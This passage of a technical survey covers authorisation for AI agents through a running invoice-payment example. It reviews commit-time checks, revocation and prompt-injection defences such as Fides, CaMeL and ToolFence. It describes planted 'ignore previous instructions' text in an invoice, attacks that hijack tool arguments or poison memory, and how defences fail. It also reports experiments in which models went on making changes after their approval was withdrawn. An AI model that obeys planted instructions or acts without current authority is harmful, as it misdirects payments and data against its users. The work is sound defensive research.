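The fifth step is simple if one system holds both the approvals and the payments. If they are separate, the payment service cannot stop the approval service from changing its records halfway through. The approval service therefore issues a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permission for this exact payment. The payment service uses up the reservation in the same operation as the payment.

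If Maya withdraws her approval after the approval service has issued a reservation, the reservation still works. If it lasts for τ and each system's clock is within ε of a common time, the payment can happen no later than τ + 2ε after the reservation is issued. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to half a second, the limit is eleven seconds. To make revocation immediate, the two services would have to coordinate on each payment or support cancelling reservations.

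Santos-Grueiro proved the protocol safe with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof assumes that every payment passes through the check, that the check and the payment happen as one indivisible step, that the systems issuing claims are honest, and that the policy lists every relevant fact. If Maya's company forgets to list the register version, the service can follow the protocol and still pay an old account. The proof covers a model of the protocol, not the software that implements it.

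### A payment queued at 16:50

Suppose the assistant submits the Orme payment at 16:50, and it waits in a queue until the payment service reaches it at 17:20. The outcome depends on what the service checks and when.

| Check | Outcome |
|---|---|
| All five parts at 16:50 only | Pays |
| The token at 17:20 | Pays, because the token is valid until midnight |
| The register entry at 17:20 | Pays, because the entry has not changed |
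| All five parts at 17:20 | Refuses, because Maya's grant expired at 17:00 |

If Maya extends the deadline at 17:10, her new approval is enough on its own to justify the payment, so it can go ahead. An hour-long reservation issued at 16:50 would also let the payment go ahead, but without her consent. The approval service should therefore never issue a reservation that outlasts the grant.

One OpenClaw advisory describes a similar case, in which the product carried out a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy. The fix checks the policy again when a gateway delivers the action to the machine that will run it. The machine runs the action slightly later, so a small gap remains between the check and the action.

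Commitment may also happen earlier than it appears to. If the bank irrevocably accepts the payment at 16:55 and moves the money at 17:20, the commitment happens at 16:55, within Maya's deadline. Zhu and Wang likewise count later settlement as part of the original commitment. "Before 17:00" could refer to the acceptance or the transfer, so whoever writes the grant has to specify which.

### How well commit-time checks worked

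Santos-Grueiro compared several kinds of check in a workflow where one service stored approvals and another stored support tickets. In the cases below, the approval was withdrawn or replaced while the ticket stayed the same.

| Protection | Approval lost before the final check | Approval lost after the final check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change made | Change made |
| Check of the ticket's version | Change made | Change made |
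| Second check of both services, separate from the change | Refused | Change made |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Refused | Refused |

Each combination gave the same result in all 15 runs. The approval always changed before the approval service issued a reservation, so these runs do not test withdrawing an approval while a reservation is active. Santos-Grueiro tested that only with simulated clocks.

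In another experiment, LangChain paused for a person's approval before updating a ticket, and the ticket or the approval changed during the wait. LangChain then made all 28 updates without current authority, whereas an adapter with the commit-time check refused all 28 in matching runs. A better model could not have prevented the error, because the model had no turn between the change and the update.

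Models can help if they learn of the change in time. In a third experiment, agents worked through 18 tasks and were told to make changes only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of its conditions no longer held. The table gives the number of unauthorised completions out of 36 runs without a commit-time check.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
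|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Claude Fable 5 showed a similar pattern, but its provider refused many of the requests, so its figures are not comparable. Without a signal, the models could not detect some changes. But even when their ordinary tools would have revealed the change, the four models in the table completed 8 to 13 of 14 tasks without authority. The status tool helped only when a model used it, and GPT-5.6 Sol consulted it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12.

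The commit-time check was certain to block every unauthorised change in this experiment, because the service and the scoring program applied the same rule. The check also refused no legitimate change in the runs where nothing had been withdrawn, which is the useful finding.

Ordinary measures of success can miss these failures. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench and withdrew it just before the agent changed anything. Four of the five models still made the change in every run, and the benchmark's scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

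### Approvals that outlive their task

Coding agents often let a user approve a command permanently, so the approval can outlast the task for which the user gave it. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eight agents and finds that four store rules that allow later actions.

| Agent | What a later action must match | Example |
|---|---|---|
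| Goose | The name of the tool | A rule for the shell tool covers any shell command |
| Gemini CLI | The name of the command | Approving `chmod 644 note.txt` allows other `chmod` commands |
| Codex | The beginning of the command | A rule for `python3 runner.py` also allows further arguments |
| OpenCode | The exact command | A different command needs a new approval |

Of the other four, Cline and Continue use settings for a capability or a tool. OpenHands keeps approvals for the current conversation, and Aider stores refusals.

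Codex writes its rules to a global file, so they apply in later sessions and in other projects. The file does not record the original task, the project or the reason for the approval. OpenCode keeps a rule within one project. Gemini CLI and Goose also save their rules to files.

These differences affect how quickly permissions accumulate. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of actions normally needing approval that no longer needed it after a series of harmless tasks. With Goose, the share was 100% after one task. With Gemini CLI, it was 12% after one task and 84% after 64. With Codex and OpenCode, it was about 12% and 11% after 64 tasks.

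Retained approvals also raised the success rate of attacks by an average of 24.9 percentage points across Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose. In simulated tests with six models, the increase reached 35.1 points for one model but was close to zero for two that rarely attempted the harmful action. Accumulated approvals allowed more of the attempted harmful actions to go through, but did not generally lead the models to attempt more of them.

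In the simulated tests, an attack counted as stopped whenever the agent had to ask for approval. A real user might approve the action anyway, so the results may overstate how much protection a new approval prompt provides.

Narrower approvals made attacks much less likely to succeed. For the four models most affected, attacks succeeded in 11.4 to 35.1% of cases when an approval covered a whole tool, and in 1.2 to 3.9% when it covered only the same operation on the same resource. No attacks succeeded when approvals ended with the task, but users then had to approve legitimate actions again in every new task.

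A command can exactly match an earlier approval even though someone has since rewritten the script it runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend storing the circumstances behind an approval and asking the user again if those circumstances change. In effect, this adds the premises from commit-time authorisation to a permanent approval. For instance, if Maya permanently approves payments to Orme, the approval should lapse when Orme's account number changes.

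### What revocation can still prevent

Suppose Maya learns at 14:00 that Orme's invoice is disputed, so she withdraws her grant. Zhou and Zhang point out that the effect of withdrawing it depends on how far each operation has progressed.

| Operation at 14:00 | Effect of withdrawing the grant |
|---|---|
| The assistant has not yet read a file | The system can block the read |
| The assistant has copied the contents into its notes | The copy remains, and needs separate rules on its use and release |
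| The assistant has submitted the payment | The payment may go ahead unless the payment service stops it |
| Alice has received the summary | Nobody can recall what she has read |

Revoking the assistant's token addresses only part of this. A sub-agent may hold a narrower token that it can use without the original, and a service that stores the result of an earlier check may keep accepting a revoked token for a while. A queued job may run under the credential of the program that processes the queue. A service that has already accepted and prepared a payment may complete it without checking the token again.

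Cancelling the task may not stop the work either. In the Model Context Protocol and in Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, cancellation is a request that the other service tries to carry out, and an acknowledgement does not prove that the work has stopped. The assistant's scheduled jobs and its requests to other services can also continue after its own process ends.

### Showing that revoked work has stopped

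Zhu and Wang define the goal as root-scoped quiescence, which means the original grant (the root) can no longer cause any new protected effect. Other work may continue, and past effects remain.

The restriction to one root matters when agents share resources. Suppose a payment sub-agent works for both Maya and Tom. Shutting it down when Maya withdraws her grant would also stop Tom's payments. The system can keep the sub-agent running for Tom, but the sub-agent may continue a job begun for Maya only if Tom's grant independently covers that exact job and the system formally reassigns the job to his grant. A job that requires approval from both of them must stop.

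The protocol has six steps:

1. The system records that Maya's grant has ended. From then on, nobody can issue or extend authority under it. The same record fixes the list of services involved and of messages still in transit between them.
2. The system identifies all tasks, tokens, jobs and prepared operations that currently rely on her grant.
3. Each service installs a fence, a block on new effects under the grant.
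4. The system accounts for each message in transit. The recipient must have accepted it, a fence must have rejected it, or it must have expired under an enforced deadline.
5. Each service signs a report on its remaining work, with evidence for each item.
6. A separate program combines the reports and decides whether the grant is quiescent.

Each message needs its own identifier because two services can both correctly report that they have no work left while a message is travelling between them.

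The services cannot all install their fences the moment Maya withdraws her grant. If the bank installs its fence at 14:02, it may still accept a payment at 14:01. That payment does not prevent quiescence, but the bank has to provide a receipt showing that it accepted the payment before installing the fence.

Each kind of unfinished work requires different evidence.

| Unfinished work | Evidence that it is closed | Insufficient evidence |
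|---|---|---|
| A task at another service | Its final status, a record of any subtasks and a fence against new effects | An acknowledgement of the cancellation request |
| A derived token | The issuer's record that it and any tokens derived from it are invalid, with a limit on how long services may go on accepting them | Revocation of the original token alone |
| A queued or scheduled job | A fence at the queue, a log without gaps and an outcome for every accepted message | An empty queue with an active timer |
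| A prepared payment | A fence at the point of payment and a record of whether the payment happened | A report that does not settle whether it happened |

The result is "quiescent" only if the evidence is complete. It is "not quiescent" if the evidence shows that something is still active, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing or contradictory. Zhu and Wang prove that a "quiescent" result is correct under their assumptions, which include honest services and a complete list of every route to an effect. They also show that if a service provides neither a complete list of its work nor an enforceable fence, no method can always reach the right answer about that service.

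Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 small scenarios on a local machine. In two runs, a worker acknowledged a cancellation and then completed an effect it had already scheduled. In another, the system had ended the grant but installed no fence, and the scheduled effect still happened. In all four runs with a fence, including one after a restart, the local service rejected the scheduled effect. These results support placing a fence where the effect occurs. But the experiment involved no outside services, so it does not show whether a bank or a mail provider would supply the required evidence. Getting that evidence is likely to be the main practical obstacle for a company like Maya's.

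### After a timeout

Suppose the assistant submits the payment at 13:59 and has received no answer when Maya withdraws her grant at 14:00. The request may never have arrived, it may be in a queue, or the payment may already have gone through. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking the grant prevents an authorised retry but does not reveal what happened to the original request.

The system has to ask the payment service about that particular request or get a record of its outcome. Until then, it should keep a record of the request, the authority under which the assistant submitted it, and the fact that its outcome is unknown. It should also treat the £500 as possibly spent, partly because a later retry could pay Orme twice.

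Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, the result stays indeterminate, and neither a longer wait nor an agent's statement that it has stopped can change it to success. This may be inconvenient for Maya, who may have to contact the bank, but a report that the payment has stopped could lead her to approve another one.

### Choosing how long each clock should run

Short-lived credentials limit the damage if revocation fails to reach a service, but they can also interrupt legitimate work, so the right duration depends on how long an operation takes. Santos-Grueiro tested reservations with 16 simultaneous operations on different records. When a single program handled all of them, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds, because the typical delay between issue and use was 342 milliseconds. With a separate program for each operation, about 95% or more finished within 100 milliseconds, and nearly all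 finished within 300.

Longer reservations did not help when all 16 operations tried to change the same record. Even with a ten-second reservation, only one operation in 16 succeeded, because the first change produced a new version of the record and invalidated the other 15 reservations.

Compared with a simpler program enforcing the same policy, CommitGate's checks added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

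The authorisation server can renew the assistant's short-lived token every few minutes without asking Maya again, as long as her approval remains valid. If she withdraws it, the server stops renewing the token, and any copies soon expire. This requires the assistant to contact the server regularly, which loses some of the benefit of tokens that agents can narrow offline.

Users have to be involved when an approval ends or a relevant fact changes. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related operations into one clearly limited request and reusing an approval while its conditions remain valid. For example, Maya could approve the payment and the email together. Reusing approvals requires care in deciding which facts matter. In some of Santos-Grueiro's tests, an approval depended on every field of a ticket, so the service refused a legitimate update after a change to a field the agent had never read.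 Maya should have to approve the payment again if Orme's account number changes, but not if its phone number does.

A refusal is less disruptive if the agent can find another authorised way to finish. In 42 runs with the commit-time check, the agent could recover by refreshing a fact, completing an earlier step or correcting the request. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30 of these runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16 and Qwen2.5-7B in 9. Stricter checks are therefore likely to leave more tasks unfinished when a company uses a less capable model.

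Different parts of a task can also have different deadlines. If a late summary does little harm, Maya could give the assistant until 18:00 to email Alice but keep the payment deadline at 17:00. An assistant that pays Orme every month while Maya is away would need a standing approval. She could limit that approval to one payment a month of up to £500, using the account in the register, and require a new approval if the account changes.

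## Tracing where instructions and values came from

An approval that lets the assistant pay Orme only into the account in the vendor register is useful only if the system can trace where an account number came from, because the digits alone don't show this. Once the assistant has read the register, the invoice and a few emails, their contents are all in the model's input, and the model can copy a number from any of them into the payment call.

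### Evidence and authority

Authorising a tool call requires knowing which text prompted it, where each argument came from, and what the user's grant lets those sources determine. Maya's request prompts the Orme payment, and the register supplies the account number because she named it as the source. If someone typed "pay up to £800" into the notes on Orme's register entry, the limit would still be £500, even though the register is the assistant's most reliable source.

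Zhou and Zhang distinguish settling a choice that a grant leaves open from enlarging the grant. In their example, a user lets an agent send a report to a partner's contact person. A trusted directory identifies that person as Alice, which settles the open choice. A retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well. Adding Bob would enlarge the grant, so someone with the authority to change it has to agree. The table applies the distinction to Maya's task.

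| Source | What it may settle | What it may not change |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor register | Orme's account number | The payee or the £500 limit |
| Orme's emailed invoice | The invoice number, and the amount up to £500 | The account number or the limit |
| Email about a change of bank | Nothing, though the assistant may tell Maya about it | Any part of the payment |
| Maya | Any choice she left open | The company's own rules |

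A user can also decide in advance that an agent may take instructions from a particular source. Zhou and Zhang mention a workflow that follows instructions from a manager's task list, within a fixed set of actions. A new item on that list then settles a choice within the grant, even though the agent finds the instruction while working.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates what influenced an action from what supports it. A false note in the assistant's memory could cause a payment to the wrong account, and a log showing that the assistant read the note would explain the payment but not justify it. Good evidence may also lack authority. A genuine letter from Orme's bank would be strong evidence of a new account number, but Maya's grant names the register, so the assistant is not authorised to use the new number until someone updates the register or Maya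 changes the grant.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because a model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. An attacker might add a line to an invoice instructing the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and forward Maya's latest email to a stranger. Attackers can also plant text in web pages, in tool descriptions, and in notes that an agent will reload during a later task.

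*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of attack by their effect on the agent's calls. In cross-tool escalation, the planted text leads the agent to use a tool the task does not need. For example, an agent asked to summarise a chat ends up emailing a private document to an outsider. In within-tool hijacking, the agent uses the expected tool but with an argument the attacker chose, such as the wrong account for a payment of the right amount.

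Developers train models to ignore planted instructions and add filters to detect them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, object that these defences work only with some probability, so they guarantee nothing. Their system, Fides, and a similar one called CaMeL are designed on the assumption that a model will sometimes obey the attacker, so both limit what untrusted text can affect.

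### How labels spread

Both systems attach labels to data. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. A copy keeps the label of the original. When a program combines two values, the result gets the join of their labels, which is at least as restrictive as either one. The result is therefore untrusted if either value is, and only people who may read both values may read it.

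Suppose Maya, Tom and Alice may read Orme's invoice, but only Maya and Tom may read Orme's contract. The readers of a document based on both are

{Maya, Tom, Alice} ∩ {Maya, Tom} = {Maya, Tom}

so the assistant may not send that document to Alice.

Summaries are harder to label than copies because it is difficult to tell which parts of its input a model used. Fides therefore gives a model's output the join of the labels on everything the model read. The summary for Alice inherits the contract's restriction even if it mentions no price. This avoids missing a flow of information, but the labels can spread to text that contains nothing sensitive. Costa and colleagues mention a less restrictive method that identifies the messages that influenced an answer and has the model write the answer again from those messages alone.

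Fides can then enforce two basic rules on tool calls. The integrity rule allows a call with consequences only if both its arguments and the decision to make it are trusted. The confidentiality rule allows the agent to send information only to people who are allowed to read it. This rule does not stop an attacker from triggering an email, but it limits who can receive the contents.

A policy can also make exceptions through declassification or its counterpart for integrity, endorsement. Endorsement lets untrusted data influence a protected decision. For example, Maya's company endorses the amount on an emailed invoice if it lets the assistant pay that amount, up to £500.

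### How Fides hides untrusted text

An ordinary agent with these labels would soon be unable to pay anyone. It would read Maya's inbox to find the invoice, its whole conversation would become untrusted, and the integrity rule would block the payment. Fides avoids this as follows:

1. When a tool returns untrusted text, Fides stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only a name, such as `#read_emails_0.body`. The conversation stays trusted.
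2. If the planner needs something from the text, it sends a question to a second model, which has no tools. Fides stores the answer in another variable and labels it untrusted.
3. The planner proposes a call that uses the variables' names. Fides fills in the values, each with its own label, and checks the call against the rules.

The company can set different rules for different arguments. For the email to Alice, it could require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message. For the payment, it could require a trusted account number.

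Sometimes the planner has to see an answer, such as whether an email contains an invoice, before it can choose the next step. Fides can restrict the second model to "yes" or "no" and show the planner the result. One bit is too little to carry a planted instruction, but Zhou and Zhang point out that it can still cause harm. If the question is whether a draft is approved for release outside the company, a false "yes" could lead the agent to disclose confidential data. A restricted format limits what an attacker can say, but the answer must still come from someone with authority to approve the release.

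#### The 2025 results

Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in an office suite, a travel site, a bank and the chat program Slack. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody attacked the agent.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with labels and rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
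| Fides, with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Attackers succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent without rules. With the rules in force, no attack succeeded by the count Costa and colleagues reached after correcting cases that the benchmark had misjudged. Fides without the rules let 21 attacks through, so hiding the text alone does not stop every attack.

Fides completed some of the tasks that the rules had blocked, but still only about half of the banking and Slack tasks. Many of the banking failures were intentional, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model at the time, handled the variables better and raised the travel score from 41% to 68%.

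The security result benefited from knowledge of the attacks, because Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company has to label fields without knowing which ones future attacks will use.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, a planning model writes the whole plan as a program before any model reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes how the work is divided. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes the plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. A second model extracts values from untrusted text, and the interpreter stores each value with tags recording its origin.

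For Maya's payment, the plan might read:

```python
invoice = find_invoice("Orme", "March")
amount  = ask_second_model("What is the amount due?", invoice)
account = look_up_register("Orme").account
make_payment("Orme", account, amount)
```

The interpreter records that `amount` depends on the invoice and `account` on the register. Before the last line runs, it applies the company's policy, a short Python function that could accept an amount from the invoice if it is no more than £500, and an account number only if it comes from the register. Text planted in the invoice could change the amount to £499, but it could not add a payment or replace the account. The tags do not show whether Maya's company owes £499.

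A practical drawback of writing the program first is that the planning model must write code to read a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs to know the format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that the tool descriptions in two benchmarks omitted the format, which CaMeL needed to achieve reasonable results. The researchers consider adding it a modest task that each company does once.

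According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a document, a case CaMeL's developers treat as outside the threats it covers. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text search counted a quotation as a successful attack.

### What later tests found

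Researchers have since run CaMeL on newer models and harder tasks. The widest comparison, in *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), covers 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small (1.7 to 12 billion parameters). The table shows results on AgentDojo, in percentages.

| Evaluation and model | Successful attacks, undefended | With CaMeL | Tasks completed, undefended | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
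| Xu and colleagues, 15 models | 16.7 | 0.1 | 59.4 | 24.9 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-max | 21.2 | 0.0 | 66.3 | 43.1 |
| *PACE*, Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0 | 0.3 | 62.6 | 35.1 |
| *PACE*, GPT-5.6-luna | 100.0 | 36.1 | 73.8 | 57.0 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in the first three rows but reduced the number of completed tasks by between a third and more than half. With small models, tasks often failed because the program did not work. Xu and colleagues found that up to 68% of a given model's runs ended without a working program, even after as many as ten repair attempts. CaMeL also used about 94,000 tokens per run, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent.

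The last row doesn't match the others. *PACE* reports the most successful group of attacks for each model, which raises its figures. Differences in how researchers adapted CaMeL or wrote its policies may explain the rest of the gap. This discrepancy is a reason not to treat zero successful attacks as a fixed property of the design.

CaMeL does much worse when an agent has to change its plan as it learns more. AgentDyn is a benchmark of such tasks, some of which require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. *PACE* reports that CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks with two of three models and 3.75% with the other, while undefended agents completed 63 to 75%. In *ActGuard* (2026), which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, CaMeL let no attacks succeed on AgentDyn but also completed no tasks under attack. It took 212 seconds per task, compared with 53.5 for the undefended agent. The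 absence of successful attacks is weak evidence of security here, because an agent that completes no tasks gives an attacker little to exploit.

CaMeL also increases token use when an agent operates a desktop. On 17 tasks in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the models' output rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000, although the agent with CaMeL had up to five attempts at each task.

Simpler defences can look better on a particular set of attacks. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, a filter that removes suspicious text, let 7.5% of attacks through and completed 90% of tasks. But when Li and colleagues spread planted instructions over many steps, 60.3% of attacks got past PromptArmor with Qwen3-max, compared with 35.2% for CaMeL.

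On WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, the later paper *PACE* reports that attacks succeeded more often with Fides than with no defence for all three models, and that agents completed fewer tasks. This is hard to interpret, because rules that block calls should not make an agent easier to attack. The result may reflect how well the labels suited web pages more than it reflects the method.

### ToolFence on a payment call

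ToolFence lets the agent change its plan but checks each tool call. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a separate model receives the authenticated request and a list of tools that the operator has reviewed. It writes a rule for each tool the task needs, and the rule gives every argument one of three source labels.

| Label | What the value must match | Example in the Orme payment |
|---|---|---|
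| Attested | An exact value from the request, or from a trusted record fixed in advance | Payee |
| Derived | A value that a named tool returned in a named field during this session | Account number, from the register |
| Free | Nothing | Payment reference |

Ordinary code replaces the rule-writing model's description of each tool's effect with the operator's, so the model cannot label a payment as harmless. But none of the three labels can set an upper limit, so Maya's company would need another rule for the £500.

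In Li and colleagues' own example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to BillPay, and planted text in a tool's output names Mallory instead. The agent might therefore propose either of these calls:

```python
send_money("BillPay", 100)
send_money("Mallory", 100)
```

A monitor that uses no language model allows a call c under a permission γ only if

StageOK ∧ ToolEffectOK ∧ BindOK ∧ (remaining uses > 0)

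These conditions require that the task has reached the right stage, the permission covers this tool and its effect, every argument satisfies its source label, and the permission has not run out. The BillPay call meets all four, so the payment goes ahead and uses up the permission. The Mallory call has the right tool, amount and stage, but BindOK fails because the permission names BillPay. The monitor stores Mallory's name as data from a tool. Such data can fill an argument if a rule names that tool as the source, but it can never create a permission.

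In Maya's case, the monitor would refuse an account number from an email because the rule allows only a number that the register returned. If the assistant had not yet consulted the register, the monitor would refuse every account number.

#### Security and completed tasks

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with several models. The table shows the results for Qwen3-max in percentages, with task completion measured when there was no attack.

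| Benchmark and attack | Successful attacks, undefended | With ToolFence | Tasks completed, undefended | With ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, planted instructions | 21.2 | 0.0 | 66.3 | 64.3 |
| ASB, planted instructions and false memories | 40.2 | 4.2 | 71.5 | 67.2 |
| MCPTox, misleading tool descriptions | 38.1 | 6.1 | 67.2 | 65.4 |
| AgentLAB, attacks spread over many steps | 76.3 | 29.4 | 62.4 | 61.1 |

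ToolFence lost far fewer tasks than CaMeL in the same study. On a sample of AgentDojo runs, it took 1.63 times as long as the undefended agent, while CaMeL took nearly 13 times as long. Much of ToolFence's security comes from its source labels. When the researchers removed the checks on arguments in a test with Llama-3.3-70B on ASB, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%.

In another test, the full set of checks wrongly accepted 5 of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from one task, in which the user's request contained the attacker's account number and described it as a new landlord's. A source check cannot catch this, because an account number that Maya types into her request counts as attested even if a fraudster phoned her and persuaded her to type it.

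#### Who may add a permission

The initial rules may omit a step that the task turns out to need, such as searching a drive for an attachment. ToolFence can then have an isolated model review the proposed call and add a permission for it. Without this review, the share of tasks completed under attack in the Llama test fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the undefended agent's share.

The review is also a weak point. Li and colleagues attribute some of the successful attacks on AgentLAB to instructions scattered across several records, which made a harmful action look like a necessary step. The reviewer, whose job was to fill in steps that the request implied, then approved permissions that were too broad. Maya's company could let a model approve additional searches but require Maya to approve any new payment.

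### What PACE's ablation credits

*PACE* is one of the few papers to compare tracing influence with checking authority. Its system has three parts. The first traces whether untrusted or secret data could reach the effect of a call, and blocks the call if it could. The second compares the call's effects with permissions derived from the authenticated request. The third adjusts how the system carries out or refuses calls, so that it does not refuse every doubtful one.

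The researchers ran 1,167 cases under all eight combinations of the three parts, using Qwen-3.8-27B. The table gives percentages for two of the benchmarks.

| Parts in use | AgentDojo, successful attacks | AgentDojo, tasks completed | AgentDyn, successful attacks | AgentDyn, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 66.7 |
| Tracing influence | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
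| Checking authority | 0.0 | 64.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 |
| All three | 0.0 | 67.2 | 0.0 | 33.3 |

Tracing influence stopped every attack on these two benchmarks but also stopped most or all of the useful work. In Maya's task, Orme's email influences nearly everything the assistant does with the invoice, including the payment she wants, so blocking everything the email influences would also block that payment. The system needs information about what she authorised to tell that payment from one an attacker wants.

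On another benchmark, PASB, tracing reduced successful attacks only from 41.4% to 31.0%, while the authority check eliminated them. The researchers credit the authority check with most of the security gain and the adjustment step with preventing needless refusals. On MCPTox, the authority check refused 99.3% of cases alone and 1.6% with the adjustment step.

Several smaller combinations were as secure as all three parts together, so the experiment does not show that a company needs all three. The experiment also used a more permissive version of PACE than the one in the researchers' proofs. This version can restore a call that tracing had blocked if the authority check accepts it, so the guarantee that no unsafe path remains does not always apply. Across the full benchmarks, PACE's task completion rate was at most about three percentage points below the undefended agent's, but on the AgentDyn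 cases in this comparison PACE completed half as many tasks.

### A trusted source can still supply a wrong value

A source label records where a value came from, but the value may still be wrong or out of date, and so may the label. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) gives the example of a record with a risk score of 0.46 and a label that gives its source as a credit check. An agent proposes to approve the transaction, and an ordinary rule would allow it because the limit for credit checks is 0.60. But the label is out of date. The record came from a sanctions screen, where the limit is 0.52, and the current score may be up to 0.10 higher than the stored one, which could put it over that limit.

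| Error considered | Highest possible score | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tag only | 0.46 | 0.52 | Allowed |
| Outdated score only | 0.56 | 0.60 | Allowed |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.52 | Refused |

CAGE tries every plausible source, applies the largest plausible change in the score to each, and allows the action only if all the resulting cases are safe. Here it blocks the action and sends the transaction to a person, whereas checking for each error separately would miss the problem.

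Someone has to decide which errors are plausible. Delattre and colleagues normally allow for one wrong tag and a measured amount of numerical change, and they exclude invented identities and sources that an attacker controls. CAGE would therefore not help if a fraudster persuaded the finance team to enter a false account for Orme. The register would return the false account number with every label correct, and the money would go to the fraudster. The company has to prevent this when staff change the register, for example by calling Orme on a phone number it already had.

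### Influence through the agent's choices

Untrusted text can affect an action without supplying any of its arguments. Suppose Maya's assistant plans to pay an invoice immediately if it offers a discount for early payment, and otherwise to ask her first. Whoever writes the invoice then decides whether the assistant asks her, even if the payee, account and amount all come from trusted sources.

This gap in Fides also allows leaks through the agent's choice of next action. Costa and colleagues accept it because closing it would be too restrictive. In effect, an agent that had used a tool able to read secrets could no longer use any tool with publicly visible effects.

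*The LLMbda Calculus* describes an extreme case in CaMeL. The planning model was told to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so it wrote a loop with a branch for each tool. The plan came from a trusted request, but the file determined which tools ran. With CaMeL's policies switched off, two attacks succeeded this way, and 138 of 141 attacks succeeded in another category of test. Switching the policies on blocked every attack, but CaMeL then completed far fewer tasks.

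The same work compares the few attacks still counted as successful against four separate systems. They are the same two kinds seen in CaMeL's original evaluation: hotel reviews quoted word for word and payments directed by a document. The researchers interpret them as a limit on what tracking where information came from can achieve. If Maya says "pay whatever this invoice says, to the account it gives", she has let the invoice determine which account is paid. The system must then either disobey her or pay the invoice even if it is forged. Maya could avoid this problem by making a narrower request, but better labels would not solve it.

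### Labels lost in summaries and memory

A summary might state that Orme's invoice is for £480 and that finance has approved it. The amount may come from the invoice and the approval from a stranger's email, but a reader couldn't tell this from the summary. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each claim in a summary to its evidence and recording which decisions each source may influence. A payment system could then look for the approval itself instead of relying on the summary.

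Memory causes the same problem over a longer period. ToolFence treats everything in memory as data, so a note that Maya approved a payment last week cannot authorise one today. This is safe, but a genuine standing approval then has to be stored elsewhere, in a record the agent cannot write to.

Systems that identify values by their contents can lose track of them when a model rewrites the text. PACE compares each argument with earlier values, including copies in several common encodings, but misses paraphrases, translations and values split into pieces. Fides avoids this by labelling everything a model writes after reading restricted text, which makes its labels spread widely. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the complete chain from a source to the action it supports, so it is hard to say how often labels disappear in long tasks.

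### Rules and sources that models supply

A model can't be relied on to report where it found an account number, although asking it would be easier. Its answer is more model output, and the email that misled it about the account could also contain an instruction to name the register as the source. Few studies have directly measured how often models name the wrong source. Xu and colleagues measured a related weakness by having agents' own models write the rules that software then enforced.

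With Progent, whose rules decide which calls to allow, attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models. Overall, 676 of 13,935 attempts succeeded (4.9%), compared with 16.7% for undefended agents. The rules were also too strict in places, and task completion without an attack fell from 59.4% to 43.8%. Larger models did not write more reliable rules. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% with the smallest model to 14.2% with the largest, partly because larger models followed planted instructions more often. The largest model tested had 35 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

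Xu and colleagues' alternative, CapLite, uses fixed code to decide what to authorise. It commits to a list of changes before the agent reads any tool results, and it accepts a recipient, account or amount only if the user's request states it exactly. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded. When there was no attack, CapLite completed 28.1% of tasks, slightly more than CaMeL. It used 17,100 tokens per run, fewer than the undefended agent. Its most common failure was a plan that omitted a necessary change.

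The rule would be awkward for Maya, who asked the assistant to use the account number in the register instead of typing it herself. CapLite would find the number in the register and ask her to confirm it. Few people know a supplier's account number by heart, so she could answer sensibly only if the question also included where the number came from.

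## Combining the restrictions of several tools

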